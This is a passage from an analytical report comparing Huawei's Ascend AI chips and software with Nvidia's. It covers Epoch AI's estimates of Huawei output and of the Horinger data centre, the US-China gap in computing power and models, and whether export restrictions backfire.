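Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384, and the company planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia links 72 GPUs in a rack. Huawei's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest, because any two GPUs in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, while messages between distant Ascend chips pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's design should suit models with many small experts, but the company hasn't published the measurements that would show how well it works.

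The software, CANN, is another handicap. Blablová and Rahman describe developers' complaints about crashes and poor documentation. Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive if Chinese laboratories run more of their work on Ascend and report problems, as Nvidia's customers have done with CUDA, but they have only just begun to do so. The rated speeds above don't reflect software problems, so the practical gap is probably wider.

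Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, still about 1% of Nvidia's output. This may be too low because it excludes chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. Those chips provide more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. In an optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

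After that, much depends on LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking layers of logic. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 while using SMIC's much older process. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic should come in 2030, but Nvidia plans something similar in 2028 with far denser layers. Large chips are also difficult to stack. If 12% of a factory's 800-square-millimetre dies work, only about 1% of two-die stacks will work (0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014) unless the factory tests the dies first. The plan still has some chance of working, because China is good at packaging and the US doesn't restrict most of the bonding tools.

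### One data centre in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The site draws 170 megawatts and has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

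The estimate comes from satellite images, in which analysts judge that a building is running if its cooling fans look blurred or steam rises from its towers. They then work out the computing power from the cooling equipment, company statements and the types of chip available. The $6.4 billion cost estimate probably reflects a standard price per watt instead of Huawei's actual costs, because the estimated cost of each building rises almost exactly in line with its power.

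Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,100 at the end of 2025, on the figures given earlier. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries could. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy, though they consider the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

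Even with 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, Horinger could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven weeks if it ran at 30% of its 16-bit rating and its buildings could work as one system. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly one-thirtieth as many operations. Horinger is therefore large enough for Huawei to train a strong model there, but the R2 failure suggests that keeping so many Ascend chips working together would be difficult.

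### The gap in computing power and the gap in models

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI, which is a sevenfold gap. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites older estimates of about fivefold and, for high-performance clusters, up to tenfold.

These figures count chips by location, so they miss what Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At a quarter, renting would add a third to what China has at home and shrink a sevenfold gap to between five- and sixfold. Nobody outside the cloud companies can check the estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the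 cloud?* notes that providers publish no figures, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how much China rents either unless it makes providers identify their customers. The forecasts were also made before the November rule had any effect.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 in July, which many in Washington saw as a big step towards the leading American models. In August, Goujon and colleagues rated China and the United States at parity in AI models.

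The delay formula in the previous section gives ten months for a sevenfold gap and tenfold yearly growth, which is close to the observed lag of some months. The match may be partly coincidence, because national totals don't show how much goes into a single model, and Chinese developers can learn from American models' outputs. The lag is also consistent with both sides' views, since sceptics can say that four years of restrictions gained less than a year, and defenders can say that the lag might have vanished without them.

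### Whether the restrictions backfire

According to Deccan Herald, White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling advanced chips to China makes companies like Huawei try less hard to catch up. On that view, restrictions give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have won.

Huawei's output rose from 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 to an estimated 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 90% before the restrictions to about half by May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. DeepSeek is planning its V5 model around Ascend chips, and Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips, which could help Huawei improve its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that such changes could move the centre of the global AI ecosystem from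 the United States to China. In August 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chips had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output, which is 4% of Nvidia's, or with the Blackwell patterns in China's best models. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that in January Chinese technology leaders themselves sounded cautious about the shortage of computing power. The restrictions also didn't create China's ambition, since its national AI plan listed hardware as a weak point in 2017, five years before they began. Much of the growth in Ascend output also came from TSMC wafers and Korean memory, which Huawei can't count on again.

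The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the opposite case. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, this is true only of chips with Chinese HBM. A hundred times Huawei's total 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making. The paper also estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That estimate holds up better, since the chips would equal 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's output this year.

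The two sides often talk about different restrictions. A ban on finished chips sends buyers to Huawei, so it can help Huawei grow. Bans on lithography machines and HBM stop Huawei from making enough good chips for those buyers, and seem unlikely to help it in the short run. A government could relax the ban on finished chips while keeping the bans on lithography machines and HBM, which is roughly what the United States did when it cleared the H200.

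A memory shortage currently limits Huawei's sales, and China wants more chips than anyone will sell it, so imported H200s would mostly add to China's total instead of replacing Ascends. They would do more damage to CANN, Huawei's software, because developers who can get Nvidia chips have little reason to struggle with it. That could matter a great deal after 2028, when memory is no longer so scarce. The argument that restrictions backfire is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for this decade. DeepSeek's attempt to train V5 on the Ascend 950 should be an early sign of whether the argument is right.
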